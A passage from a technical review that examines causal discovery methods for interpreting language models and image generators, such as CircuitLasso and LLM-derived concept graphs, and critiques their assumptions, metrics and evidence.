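for p variables and n cases. Using 100 times as many texts therefore makes the threshold 10 times smaller. This helps with effects that nearly cancel, but not with exact cancellation, balanced exclusive-or rules or determinism. Activations are cheap to collect, but accurate concept labels are not, and more data doesn't correct systematic labelling errors. Collecting activations at 1,000 positions in one post doesn't produce 1,000 independent cases either.

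The greatest advantage is direct intervention. Mazaheri and colleagues use it to replace the faithfulness condition with a milder assumption: if one variable affects another only through a direct arrow, changing the first must change the second. Their algorithm first intervenes on each variable alone. In the exercise example, changing exercise changes appetite, and changing appetite changes weight. These results leave open whether exercise also affects weight directly, so the algorithm then holds appetite fixed and changes exercise. Weight changes, so the algorithm keeps the direct arrow that PC missed.

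In simulations with ten variables and about 25 arrows, this method made about 4 errors when the interventions were strong and the researchers could hold any number of variables fixed. When they added cancelling paths, methods that rely on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors, while the new method still recovered most of the graph. With weak interventions and no added cancellation, it did no better than the others.

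For n variables, the algorithm needs up to about n² interventions, some of which fix as many as n − 1 variables at once. Testing all 9,504 possible arrows between GPT-2 small's heads is feasible, but the model also has 3,072 feed-forward units in each layer, which gives more than 620 million possible arrows between units in different layers.

Mazaheri and colleagues still assume causal sufficiency. In a network, however, we can run the same text with and without an intervention, so the rest of the text can't explain any difference between the two runs. This comparison also reveals exclusive-or rules. If we gave every review in the example positive wording, half would still be "sarcastic", so the overall share would not change. But comparing each review before and after would show that the label flipped whenever the wording changed.

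Interventions can also reveal too many connections. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that changing a single neuron affects every neuron downstream, so the resulting causal graph merely reproduces the network's architecture. To get a useful graph, researchers have to decide how large an effect must be to count as a connection, and the graph depends on the threshold they choose.

The size of the intervention matters too. Ahmad and colleagues point out that setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, changes its signal by a different amount for each prompt. Two experiments described as removing the same neuron may therefore measure quite different effects. Kumar and Ahuja's objection about unnatural activations also applies to large changes.

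## What happened when causal discovery was run on a model's activations?

Researchers have linked causal discovery to the internals of language models since at least 2023, when *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* proposed a causal reading of self-attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. The paper drew on discovery algorithms that allow for hidden common causes and selection bias. More recent work mostly looks for graphs among neurons, attention heads or sparse autoencoder features.

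### Regression in layer order

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look for circuits, which are small sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits estimate what would happen if one intervened on each connection, which becomes expensive when there are many components. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations once and then predicts each component from earlier ones:

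minimize ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

X has one row per component and one column per prompt, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from component i to component j. The second term, the lasso penalty, sets weak arrows to zero. The method allows arrows only from earlier layers to later ones, and from attention to feed-forward units within a layer.

This fixed order is the main difference from NOTEARS, which has to learn each arrow's direction. Yin and colleagues point out that Reisach and colleagues' objection to NOTEARS therefore doesn't apply, because differences in variance can't reverse an arrow.

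They tested CircuitLasso on *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 86 transformers trained to contain known circuits. The test used 16 synthetic tasks and the indirect-object task, which uses sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to approximate the effect of interventions, and a more accurate version called EAP-ig.

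An error in the table is a missing or extra connection. The figures for the synthetic tasks are averages of the published results for each task. The figures for the indirect-object task are derived from the overall averages.

| Method | Errors per synthetic task | True connections found | Errors on the indirect-object task | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 2.35 | 43% | about 16 | 16.3 s |
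| CircuitLasso, non-linear | 2.06 | — | about 15 | about 60 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.19 | 50% | about 16 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.08 | 33% | about 12 | 33.7 s |
| Empty graph | 3.31 | 0% | — | — |

As Yin and colleagues claim, CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-ig and almost as accurate. But neither was very accurate. Nine of the 16 synthetic circuits have only two connections, and EAP-ig found exactly one of the two in each. On two other tasks, every method made more errors than an empty graph would have. *InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't recover its circuits won't give accurate results on state-of-the-art models. By that standard, none of these methods can yet supply a trustworthy component graph.

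### What a connection in the skeleton means

Yin and colleagues call their result a dependency skeleton, a sparse map of which components influence which others. They don't claim that it is a full causal graph, and they warn against reading the strengths as causal effects. They treat whatever the regression fails to predict as linearization error, not noise, because activations are deterministic. They don't appeal to any identifiability theorem, which would prove that the data determine the graph. Such theorems require causal sufficiency, suitable noise and linear relationships, and the researchers accept that a transformer satisfies these conditions only approximately.

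These caveats are right, but even "influence" may be too strong a word for what a regression finds. Leaving one component out of the table can produce a strong arrow from another that merely correlates with it, just as leaving out light sensitivity made headache look important in the invented posts.

Yin and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the skeleton conservative, because it removes weak dependencies whether they are real or come from omitted causes. Strong dependencies that come from omitted causes remain in the skeleton.

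A misleading arrow of this kind may have appeared when Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. They used 8,551 sentences from a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and 32,768 features per layer, so each feature had nearly four times as many possible causes in the previous layer as there were sentences. The resulting graph has an arrow from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call this a spurious correlation, probably due to the two concepts appearing in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry." Because they averaged each feature over the whole sentence, the features for two words can correlate wherever the words appear in it.

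The graph also shows "-self" features linked from layer 8 to layer 12. A transformer carries each layer's output forward to the next, so we would expect such links even if the later layers did nothing with the information.

Yin and colleagues' interpretation of another pair of arrows confuses a graph of causes in the world with a graph of the network's computation. They count the arrow from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10 as a cause-and-effect relationship, and they describe the arrow from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9 as anti-causal. But the method imposed both directions by following the layer order. Although people eat because they are hungry, a network could well use the word "ate" to recognize that a sentence is about hunger.

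The last step of the graph links features to a label for whether the sentence really is acceptable. This step therefore trains a new linear classifier on GPT-2's features instead of explaining a decision GPT-2 made. The classifier was right on 72.8% of the test sentences, compared with 69.1% for a version with almost no weight on any feature, so the features added little.

Yin and colleagues removed features from GPT-2 itself, and the features they selected performed about as well in this test as those chosen by SHIFT, a method based on interventions. They removed the arrows between features only from the fitted linear model, so they did not test those connections in GPT-2.

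CircuitLasso looks more useful as a quick way to find relevant features. One experiment used a classifier trained to predict people's professions from biographies, in data where profession was strongly correlated with gender. With features from Gemma 2 9B, the original classifier was right 70.8% of the time on balanced data. Zeroing features that a person had identified as gender-related raised this to 81.5%, and then retraining the classifier raised it to 96.9%. Finding the features took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting them. The experiment used a single layer and no arrows between features.

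### A causal graph within one layer

*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the arrows in its graphs capture causal dependencies between concepts, and offers a score based on interventions as evidence.

They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 examples from each of three sets of reasoning questions: ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. They averaged the activations of layer 12 over each prompt, trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, and kept the 64 features that were active most often. For each dataset, they then fitted a graph W by minimizing

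‖C − CW‖² + λ₁ Σ |Wᵢⱼ| + λ₂ h(W)

h(W) = Tr(e^(W∘W)) − 64

C has one row per example and one column per feature. The term h(W) penalizes cycles. Meherab and colleagues call it the DAGMA penalty, but they use the NOTEARS formula, which lacks DAGMA's log-determinant. Either formula can enforce an acyclic graph, so the naming error by itself matters little.

A bigger concern is that the penalty, h, never reached zero. Meherab and colleagues report values of about 0.0005 and call this effectively zero. For two features with arrows of strength w and v in opposite directions, h is approximately (wv)². A value of 0.0005 therefore allows a loop in which both arrows have a strength of 0.15, which is above the 0.01 threshold for an arrow to count in their score.

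Because all 64 features come from the same layer, no arrow between them can represent a step in GPT-2's computation. The method also learns the arrows' directions from the data by minimizing squared error, as NOTEARS does, so the directions may depend on the scale of the features.

### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

To test the graph, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero and measure how much the predictions for its downstream features change:

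Δᵢ = (1/|Dᵢ|) Σⱼ ‖ (CW)ⱼ with cᵢ = 0 − (CW)ⱼ ‖₁

Dᵢ is the set of features that feature i points to, and the sum runs over this set. The important point is that CW is the output of the fitted linear model. Setting cᵢ to zero removes one term from a weighted sum, so the formula simplifies to

Δᵢ = (total activation of feature i) × (average strength of its outgoing arrows)

Anyone with the table of activations and the fitted graph can calculate this without running GPT-2 again. The "intervention" therefore changes the researchers' model of the activations, not GPT-2 itself.

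The Causal Fidelity Score compares the 20 features that have the most outgoing arrows to 20 random features. For each pair, it divides the top feature's Δ by the random feature's Δ, treating any denominator below 0.001 as 0.001 and capping the ratio at 10. The score is the average of these ratios. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the graph does no better than chance.

An invented example shows how the score can be high even when the selected features have no unusual effects.

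| Feature | Total activation | Strength of outgoing arrows | Δ | Selected feature's Δ divided by this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 15 | — |
| Random, with an arrow | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 1 |
| Random, without arrows | 50 | none | 0 | 15,000, capped at 10 |

If half of the random features have no outgoing arrows, the score is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. The published score is 5.654, compared with 1.032 for random selection.

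Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that random features often have no outgoing arrows and that many ratios reach the cap. They conclude that 5.654 is a lower bound on the true advantage. They also suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows, which would be a fairer comparison. In the invented example, that change would reduce the score from 5.5 to 1.

The reported score for random selection, 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three datasets, is also puzzling. If half of all features had no outgoing arrows, comparing random features with other random features would give at least 2.75, because a quarter of the pairs would have an effect only in the numerator and score 10, and another quarter would have effects in both the numerator and the denominator and average at least 1. The reported score is therefore hard to reconcile with many features having no outgoing arrows, unless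 the researchers calculated it differently.

The score also doesn't seem to depend on whether the model did any reasoning. It was highest, at 5.771, on LogiQA, where the prompts contained almost no words because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. Meherab and colleagues nevertheless attribute this score to the clean deductive structure of the questions.

The comparisons with other ways of choosing features have the same weakness, because the graph method picks features by counting arrows in W and the score then measures their effects in W. Choosing the features whose activations varied most scored 3.382, and choosing the most strongly active ones scored 2.479. The differences are statistically significant, with p below 0.0001. They can show that the fitted graph has a few well-connected features and many poorly connected ones, but not that changing any of these features would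 affect GPT-2.

### Unique answers from stronger assumptions

Other researchers have tried to prove that their methods recover the right concepts. They use identifiability theory, which describes when only one answer fits the data. For hidden concepts, the answer is usually unique except for the order and scale of the concepts. These proofs always depend on assumptions about how the data arose.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, assume that the activations at each token are a linear mixture of hidden concepts zₜ, which follow

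zₜ = Σ_τ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ

B_τ holds the effects of concepts τ tokens earlier, M holds the effects between concepts at the same token, and εₜ is independent noise. Their theorem assumes that:

- the concepts have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere
- earlier concepts change the distribution of later ones in enough different ways
- connections are sparse, so that no concept has a neighbour connected to all of its other neighbours
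- two concepts connected at the same token have different causes at earlier tokens, which is needed only for recovering the graph

The first assumption can't be strictly true of a language model. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, and each produces one set of activations, so the activations can't fill a continuous space. The assumption may still be a useful approximation. The sparsity assumption is harder to check because that would require knowing the graph.

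On synthetic data that followed the equation, the method recovered the concepts well, with an average correlation of about 0.9 for up to 1,024 concepts. An earlier non-linear method ran out of memory with more than 200 concepts. Song and colleagues then trained their model on 50 million tokens of text processed by Pythia-160M. Most of their examples use 3,072 concepts, although the activations have only 768 dimensions. They note that using 768 concepts matches their theory.

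In legal texts, the method found an arrow from a feature for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed". To measure how much such relationships stand out, Song and colleagues divided the strength of the arrow by the standard deviation of all the entries in B. The ratio was 19.95 for their method and 0.54 for a regression on ordinary sparse autoencoder features. But their method includes a penalty that pushes entries towards zero, which can inflate the ratio. In a table of 10,000 entries where one is 0.5 and the rest are zero, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the ratio is 100.

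It's also unclear whether the arrow describes anything Pythia does, though it is good evidence about the order of words in court decisions. The model was reading existing text, so the "affirmed" feature could be active simply because a court had written "affirmed". A feature also doesn't directly affect features at later tokens in its own layer, because a transformer layer reads earlier tokens through the output of the layer below.

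*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) focuses on concepts that affect a chosen behaviour and doesn't try to find causal links between them. In its example, a model predicts from a biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It usually predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but its prediction for accountants depends on gender. This gives four groups of biographies: people in high-income occupations, people in low-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, and women in medium-income occupations.

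The first assumption is that the log-odds between any two groups are a linear function of the concepts. The second is that, for every concept, there is a pair of groups where changing that concept alone moves at least some cases from one group to the other, and changing any other single concept never does. In the salary example, gender is that concept for the two medium-income groups, and occupation is for the others.

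Simple rules can break the second assumption. Suppose a classifier outputs "migraine" if a post mentions either headache or light sensitivity. If a post mentions neither, adding either one would change the label, so more than one concept can make the difference. A rule that requires both symptoms also breaks the assumption, because the missing symptom can be either one. Dividing the posts into more than two groups might solve the problem, but someone would have to know which groups to use.

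Goyal, Daumé and colleagues tested the method on language models' activations for real biographies, with simulated answers that satisfied the assumptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.86 out of 1 on disentanglement, which measures whether each learned feature captures only one concept. A similar network without the second assumption scored 0.05. Sparse autoencoder features reached at most 0.76, even when the researchers used the true concepts to choose the best features.

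The researchers also studied real refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The method produced two dimensions, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic, and the groups of prompts differed along one dimension at a time. But the training objective rewards this arrangement, so the result is weak evidence that Llama's refusals depend on two such concepts. The researchers say that the assumption cannot be verified in this case.

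### A graph tested on a real generator

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied PC to sparse autoencoder features from image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. These models start from noise and remove it step by step. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder at each of three steps and used PC to connect features across them. In one graph, a feature for a cat's whole face at the noisiest step leads to features for its eyes and mouth at a later step.

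Their theorem assumes the faithfulness condition, that the image contains all the information about the concepts, that the concepts vary smoothly and in enough different ways, and that the true graph is sparse enough to give each concept a distinctive pattern of connections. In their theory, the parts cause the whole, so wheels and a frame are causes of "bicycle". The generator works in roughly the opposite order, determining the overall shape before the details. The theorem is therefore about the concepts behind the images, and an arrow in that graph need not match a step in the generator's computation.

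Kong and colleagues provide stronger evidence from real models than the other studies, because they changed features inside the generator and looked at the resulting images. Strengthening the whole-face feature changed the entire face, while strengthening the eye feature mainly changed the eyes. They also generated images from 10,000 captions with the most active feature turned off at one step. A standard measure of visual difference between the original and altered images was 0.220 when the feature was turned off at the noisiest step, 0.020 at the middle one and 0.002 at the last.

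These experiments support the claim that earlier steps control broader features of the image, but they don't test PC's individual arrows. That would require changing the face feature and checking whether the eye and mouth features change more than features that PC left unconnected. The graph also depends on how many features the autoencoder may use at once. With many, the graph became too dense to read, and with very few, it lost connections needed to explain the cat's face. Kong and colleagues recommend a number in between, but a graph that is easy to read may not match the generator.

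## Can a concept graph learned from an LLM's answers show how it classifies?

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues build a concept graph from a language model's answers, without using its activations. They have the model classify texts, name the concepts that separate the labels, judge each concept in each text, and rewrite the texts to change the concepts. A causal discovery algorithm then produces a graph that ends at the model's prediction. The graph should describe how the model combines concepts across a whole task, which a list of separate concept effects doesn't do.

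They describe COAT, a 2024 method for finding causes in the world, as the closest earlier method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, give the example of an online seller who wants to know what affects customers' ratings but has only their written reviews. A language model proposes factors and reads their values from the reviews. A discovery algorithm checks which factors help to predict the rating, and the language model then proposes more, concentrating on reviews whose ratings the current factors explain badly. The first version of COAT looked only for the rating's Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes all the others useless for predicting the rating. The 2026 paper extends COAT to look for a fuller graph of the kind FCI produces.

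In COAT, customers supply the ratings and the language model is a measuring instrument, so it makes an error if it reads a complaint as praise. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues replace the true labels with the model's own predictions. They are trying to explain the model, so their graph should also capture such misreadings.

### From a papaya to a graph

The researchers illustrate the method with a model that decides whether a papaya is tasty. One text reads "Today I ate a bright orange, mushy papaya." The dataset may label this papaya "tasty", but the model predicts "not tasty", perhaps because it associates mushiness with overripe fruit. In the first phase, they discard the true label and keep the model's prediction.

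In the second phase, the model receives small batches of texts with equal numbers of each predicted label and proposes concepts that separate them, such as softness, colour and origin. It then annotates every text with a value for each concept, which is the set of labels it marks the concept as supporting in that text. With two labels there are four possible values: "tasty", "not tasty", both, or neither because the text doesn't mention the concept. Here softness supports "not tasty" and colour supports "tasty". A concept stays on the list only if it supports some labels but not others in a large enough share of the texts. The required share is one divided by the number of labels, or half in this case, so origin is dropped if too few texts mention where the papaya came from.

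The third phase produces more texts because the originals cover few of the possible combinations of concept values. The disease task has three labels, and each concept has eight possible values, so five concepts have 32,768 combinations, while the dataset has only 1,448 posts.

To edit the papaya text, the program takes one concept, softness, and picks a label at random, say "tasty". Softness doesn't yet support that label, so the program asks the model to rewrite the text until it does. (If softness already supported the label, the program would ask for the opposite.) The model writes "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya", then annotates its new text. The program accepts the text on two conditions:

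- softness now supports "tasty"
- no more than one or two of the other concepts, depending on the setting, have changed value

If the text fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. If the text is accepted, the model then edits it to change the next concept. Each original text goes through 11 rounds, and each round tries to change every concept once, so five concepts can yield up to 55 new texts. The second condition is weak when there are few concepts. The papaya example has only one other concept, colour, and allows one unintended change, so a rewrite that also made the fruit green would pass.

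Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues call this step MCMC-inspired, after Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a large space through many small random changes. In standard MCMC, the rule for accepting a change comes from a target distribution, and the states the chain visits eventually form a sample from that distribution. This step has no target distribution, so although the chains reach many new combinations, it's unclear what population of texts the resulting graph describes.

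In the fourth phase, Forré and Mooij's σ-connection-graph algorithm, σ-CG, learns the graph from the concept values and predictions. The researchers chose it because it allows cycles. They also require that no arrow enters the text, no arrow leaves the prediction, and the text affects the prediction only through the concepts.

### How well the parents predict

The experiments cover Google's Gemini 2 Flash and two models with public weights, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-OSS-20b. The tasks are diagnosing LIBERTy's synthetic patients from their posts, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and choosing the better of two responses to a question from Reddit. Running the whole procedure on Gemini cost about $540.

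Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test how well each node's parents, the concepts with arrows into it, predict its value. They fit a logistic regression on the parents and compare it with a regression on each set of concepts that leaves out at least one parent. Each cell in the table gives the parents' accuracy in predicting the model's label, followed by the average accuracy of the alternative sets.

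| Model | Diagnosis | Film reviews | Choosing a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 67% / 61% | 80% / 77% | 79% / 74% |
| gpt-OSS-20b | 67% / 59% | 84% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% / 56% | 80% / 75% | 64% / 62% |

The parents did better in all nine cases, by 2 to 8 percentage points. They also predicted the values of other concepts better, by 1 to 11 points.

However, the comparison favours large parent sets. Gemini used four concepts for diagnosis. If all four had arrows into the prediction, the alternatives would be the 14 smaller sets, which contain two concepts on average. The full set would probably outperform these on average even if the algorithm had connected every concept to the prediction. Comparing sets of the same size would be fairer.

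The researchers reason that a node's parents should make the remaining concepts unnecessary for predicting it. One could test this for the label by adding another concept to its parents and checking whether accuracy improves, but the first experiment excludes every set that contains all the parents. A second experiment includes these larger sets, and the parents still beat most combinations.

That second experiment also compared graphs learned with and without the edited texts. Adding the edits generally improved predictions, and the researchers conclude that this step is necessary. But they had expanded the test texts with the same editing procedure, which gave training on edited texts an advantage. The result doesn't show that the edits make the graph a better account of how the model classifies ordinary posts. The accuracies in the table come from random splits of the expanded data, apparently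 without keeping versions of the same post together, so a regression's training data could include near-copies of its test texts.

Even a perfect score would leave the direction of the arrows untested. Arrows can only point into the prediction, so any concept connected to it automatically becomes a parent. The researchers acknowledge that their test covers only immediate parents, not longer chains in which one concept affects a second, which then affects the label.

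### Stable graphs and similar concepts

On the diagnosis and film-review tasks, the researchers also checked whether the graph stopped changing as they added more edited texts. At each stage they learned ten graphs from random subsets and kept the arrows that appeared in at least five. The resulting graph eventually stopped changing for Gemini and Qwen, but for gpt-OSS-20b the differences between stages shrank without ever reaching zero. The paper's main text reports that the differences drop to zero and mentions this exception only in the appendix.

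A graph is stable if more texts from the same procedure would not change it. If the model makes consistent errors when annotating fever, the resulting arrows will be stable too.

The choice of concepts is probably less stable. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues extracted concepts only once per model and task, and they warn that different batches might have produced a different list. On film reviews, Gemini's list included sincerity and focus, while Qwen's included audience appeal and emotional impact. The researchers suggest, as one of their main conclusions, that the models rely on different reasoning mechanisms. But two runs of the same model might differ just as much, especially since the extraction used some randomness.

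On the disease data, the three lists were almost identical: fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, plus fatigue for Qwen and gpt-OSS-20b. The researchers take this as evidence that the method recovers the symptoms used to generate the posts. However, all five concepts appear in the prompt for extracting concepts, which contains a toy example with three patients, one with sensitivity to light, one with facial pressure and nasal congestion, and one with high fever and extreme fatigue. The lists also omit headache and dizziness, which Toker and colleagues used to generate the posts.

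Some of the film-review concepts nearly restate the label, such as "recommendation" and "overall quality" for gpt-OSS-20b. A review whose overall quality supports "positive" is more or less a positive review, so an arrow from that concept to the label explains little.

### A symptom's value can contain the diagnosis

Here the value of the concept "headache" records which diseases the headache fits, whereas in most of the methods covered so far it records whether the patient reports one. The annotation prompt instructs the model to judge the fit in the context of the whole description, so the value can carry information about other symptoms.

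Suppose a model annotates the 200 invented posts, in which the label is "migraine" exactly when the patient mentions light sensitivity.

| Symptoms in the post | Posts | Value of headache | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | fits migraine | migraine |
| Headache only | 30 | fits sinusitis and influenza | other |
| Light sensitivity only | 10 | absent | migraine |
| Neither | 70 | absent | other |

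Knowing whether a post mentions a headache lets us predict at most 160 of the 200 labels. Knowing the model's headache annotation lets us predict 190, because that annotation also depends on light sensitivity. This resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck. If light sensitivity were missing from the list of concepts, headache would look like an excellent explanation of the label.

The motive for this design is reasonable, since the same symptom can point to different diseases depending on how the patient describes it, and a value of "present" would hide this. But an arrow from headache to the prediction then means that the disease the model links to the headache is associated with the disease it predicts for the patient. This is a weaker and less surprising claim than that headaches affect the diagnosis.

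### Two readings of the same text

The model annotates and classifies in separate runs. In the published prompts for the disease task, the classification prompt contains the patients' descriptions but not the annotations, and the model has to give a short explanation and a diagnosis. The annotation prompt contains the descriptions and the list of symptoms, and the model has to give a value for each symptom.

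Suppose someone changed a stored annotation from "light sensitivity fits migraine" to "light sensitivity absent" and left the post unchanged. The diagnosis would stay the same, because the annotation is not part of the model's input when it classifies. An intervention on the annotation itself therefore has no effect on the prediction. The same network produces both from the same post.

An arrow from light sensitivity to the prediction could still describe something inside the classification run, with the annotation as a stand-in, but only if the model assesses light sensitivity the same way in both runs. It may not, because the annotation prompt makes the model consider every listed symptom, whereas a classifier could predict "migraine" from one telling phrase and never assess the patient's nasal congestion.

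*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that a concept graph learned from an LLM's answers shows how it classifies. In its experiments, language models had to make the smallest edit that would change their own prediction, but their edits were generally too small to change it. A model's answers about what matters to its decision can therefore be wrong about what actually affects it.

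The diagnosis results also fit poorly with the idea that the annotations capture what the classifier uses. Each annotation names the diseases that a symptom supports, which should make the final diagnosis easy to predict. Yet Gemini's parent concepts predicted only 67% of its diagnoses. Random word selection can't explain the other 33%, because the researchers turned it off for labelling. The list may lack important concepts, the regression may miss combinations of symptoms, or the edited posts may contain conflicting evidence. The graph assumes that the text affects the prediction only through the listed concepts, and these results give that assumption little support.

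Two details of the classification prompt could also affect the labels. The model classifies several posts at once, so one post might influence the label of another. The prompt also makes influenza the default when no condition stands out. If an edit removes light sensitivity from a post and leaves only vague complaints, the label may change from "migraine" to "influenza" even though nothing in the post suggests influenza.

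Separate runs aren't always a problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also uses separate prompts to have the same model label a text, edit it and label the result. The claim is only that the edit changes the label, and the last run tests that directly.

### When the diagnosis comes first

Putting the label last makes sense within a single classification run. But the annotations come from a different run, in which the model may form an overall diagnosis first and then match each symptom to a disease.

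Suppose the model has the overall impression "migraine" for half of the posts. Its prediction always matches this impression, and two symptom annotations each match it 80% of the time, independently of each other. The annotations then agree in 68% of posts (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but among posts with the same prediction they are independent.

The simplest graph for this pattern has arrows from the prediction to both symptom annotations, but the constraint rules it out. An algorithm that removed the connection between the annotations and then pointed every remaining arrow at the prediction would produce symptom → prediction ← symptom. Readers would conclude that the model weighs two separate symptoms to reach a diagnosis, when the diagnosis shaped how it interpreted both.

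The resulting graph also contradicts the data, because it implies that the two annotations are independent overall and so agree in only 50% of posts. Under the faithfulness condition, no graph in which the prediction is an endpoint can fit both the overall agreement and the independence among posts with the same prediction, so a discovery algorithm that has to return such a graph will return one that doesn't fit the data.

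### What the edits repair and what they add

Editing the texts does address the biggest weakness of a graph learned from ordinary posts, which is that their symptoms are already correlated. Take the 200 invented posts again and add an edited version of each, with the headache removed if it was there and added if it wasn't. If every edit changes only the headache, the combined data look like this:

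| | Light sensitivity present (label "migraine") | Light sensitivity absent (another label) | Share labelled "migraine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache present | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Headache absent | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Headache no longer predicts the label, and PC would correctly leave it unconnected. The original posts had given 75% and 12.5%.

Now suppose that when the rewriter removes the headache from the 90 posts with both symptoms, it also removes the light sensitivity from 60 of them. The bottom row becomes 40 and 160, so the share labelled "migraine" falls to 20% without a headache but stays at 50% with one. If light sensitivity is on the list, an algorithm can still infer that headache doesn't affect the label. But it will connect the two symptoms because of how the model rewrites posts, not how it classifies them.

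These edits would pass the acceptance rule because only one other concept changed. The worked example in the editing prompt encourages such edits. It adds a headache to a post by describing one that "worsens with light exposure", then describes the other symptoms as unchanged. Another model's rewrites did poorly on the same disease data in LIBERTy, as described earlier, which is a further reason for caution.

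If every edit changed only its target, repeated edits would gradually remove correlations between the concepts. Any remaining connections in the graph must come from correlations left over from the original posts, from edits with side effects, or from how the model annotates. None of these requires one concept to affect another while the model classifies.

The limit on side effects can also hide connections. If changing fever usually changes how a model interprets three other symptoms, the program will reject most edits to fever. The data will then include only the unusual cases in which fever changed almost alone, so fever will look less connected than it is. This is a form of selection, which σ-CG assumes is absent.

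### Copies and lost comparisons

The texts in one chain are far from independent. They descend from the same post, so they may share the same patient, job, hobby and phrasing. This matters because σ-CG weighs its evidence. In their experiments, Forré and Mooij give the result of each independence test a weight of

λ = log p − log α

where p is the test's p-value and α is a threshold such as 0.01. A positive weight favours independence, and a negative one favours a connection. A p-value of 0.05 gives a weight of about +1.6. Copying every row five times adds no information, but in a standard chi-squared test with one degree of freedom it lowers the p-value to about 0.00001 and changes the weight to −6.7. Edited versions of a post aren't exact copies, but they can exaggerate the evidence in the same way.

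The researchers also give up an advantage of the algorithm they chose. σ-CG can use experiments if its input specifies which variables the experimenter set in each one, and it tests each experiment's data separately. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues put all the accepted texts in one table, so the algorithm has no information about which concept an edit targeted or which text came before it.

Comparing a post with its own edited version is valuable because it rules out differences between patients as an explanation. Once the texts are in one table, those differences become possible hidden causes again.

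### A judge that depends on the order

An LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two responses. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues found that swapping the responses changed the verdict in over 30% of cases, so they present each pair in both orders and run a separate chain of edits for each order.

Balancing the orders stops position from being confused with other concepts, such as clarity, but position still affects the verdicts. Suppose swapping the responses changes the winner in 30% of pairs. A rule based only on the responses' content picks the same winner in both orders, so it must disagree with one of the judge's two verdicts on each of these pairs. It can therefore match at most 85% of all verdicts, however good its concepts are. The graph has no node for position, so a reader who saw only the graph would not learn about one of the largest influences on the judge.

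The graphs for this task also depend much more on generated text. The qualities that make a good answer about nutrition may not matter for a question about programming, so the researchers learn a separate graph for each question. There are 48 graphs for Gemini, 18 for Qwen and 10 for gpt-OSS-20b. Each starts from a single pair of responses. The judge first rewrites this pair many times to vary the concepts, with no limit on what else changes, and the chains start from these rewrites. Each graph therefore describes how the judge treats variations on one exchange, nearly all of which it wrote.

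### A summary of behaviour under edits

The method is best defended by the weaker claim that a concept graph could summarize how a model's labels respond to changes in the text, without describing the steps of any single run. The separation between annotation and classification then matters much less, because the classifier reads the edited text and the annotation only records what changed. Using the model's own annotations is an advantage, because a model may treat "mushy" as a sign of poor taste where a person would not. The method also needs no human labels or access to the model's weights.

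It is legitimate to study how a model's behaviour changes when its prompt is edited. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this to explain unexpected behaviour in language models' responses to a wide range of prompts. An AI investigator proposes a cause and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The record pairs every edit with its result, so readers can check each causal claim.

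Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues generate much of the material for such checks, but they don't report how often the label changed after an edit to each concept. Their arrows into the prediction are therefore best read as suggestions about which edits will change the label. The accuracy table modestly supports these suggestions, at least for edited texts. For Gemini and Qwen, on diagnosis and film reviews, generating a few more texts also doesn't change the arrows.

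The arrows between concepts have less support, even on this modest reading, because side effects of the rewriting can produce them. The researchers warn that a model's annotations and its checks on its own edits may be wrong, and that these errors can spread through later phases. They recommend human audits, outside validation or agreement between several models. These checks would help establish that an edit changed what it was supposed to change, which the behavioural reading requires. But they would not support the paper's larger claim that the graph reflects the model's internal reasoning, because people and other models can check only the texts and annotations, which don't show what the network computed when it chose the label.

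## How can a concept graph be tested against the model's actual computation?

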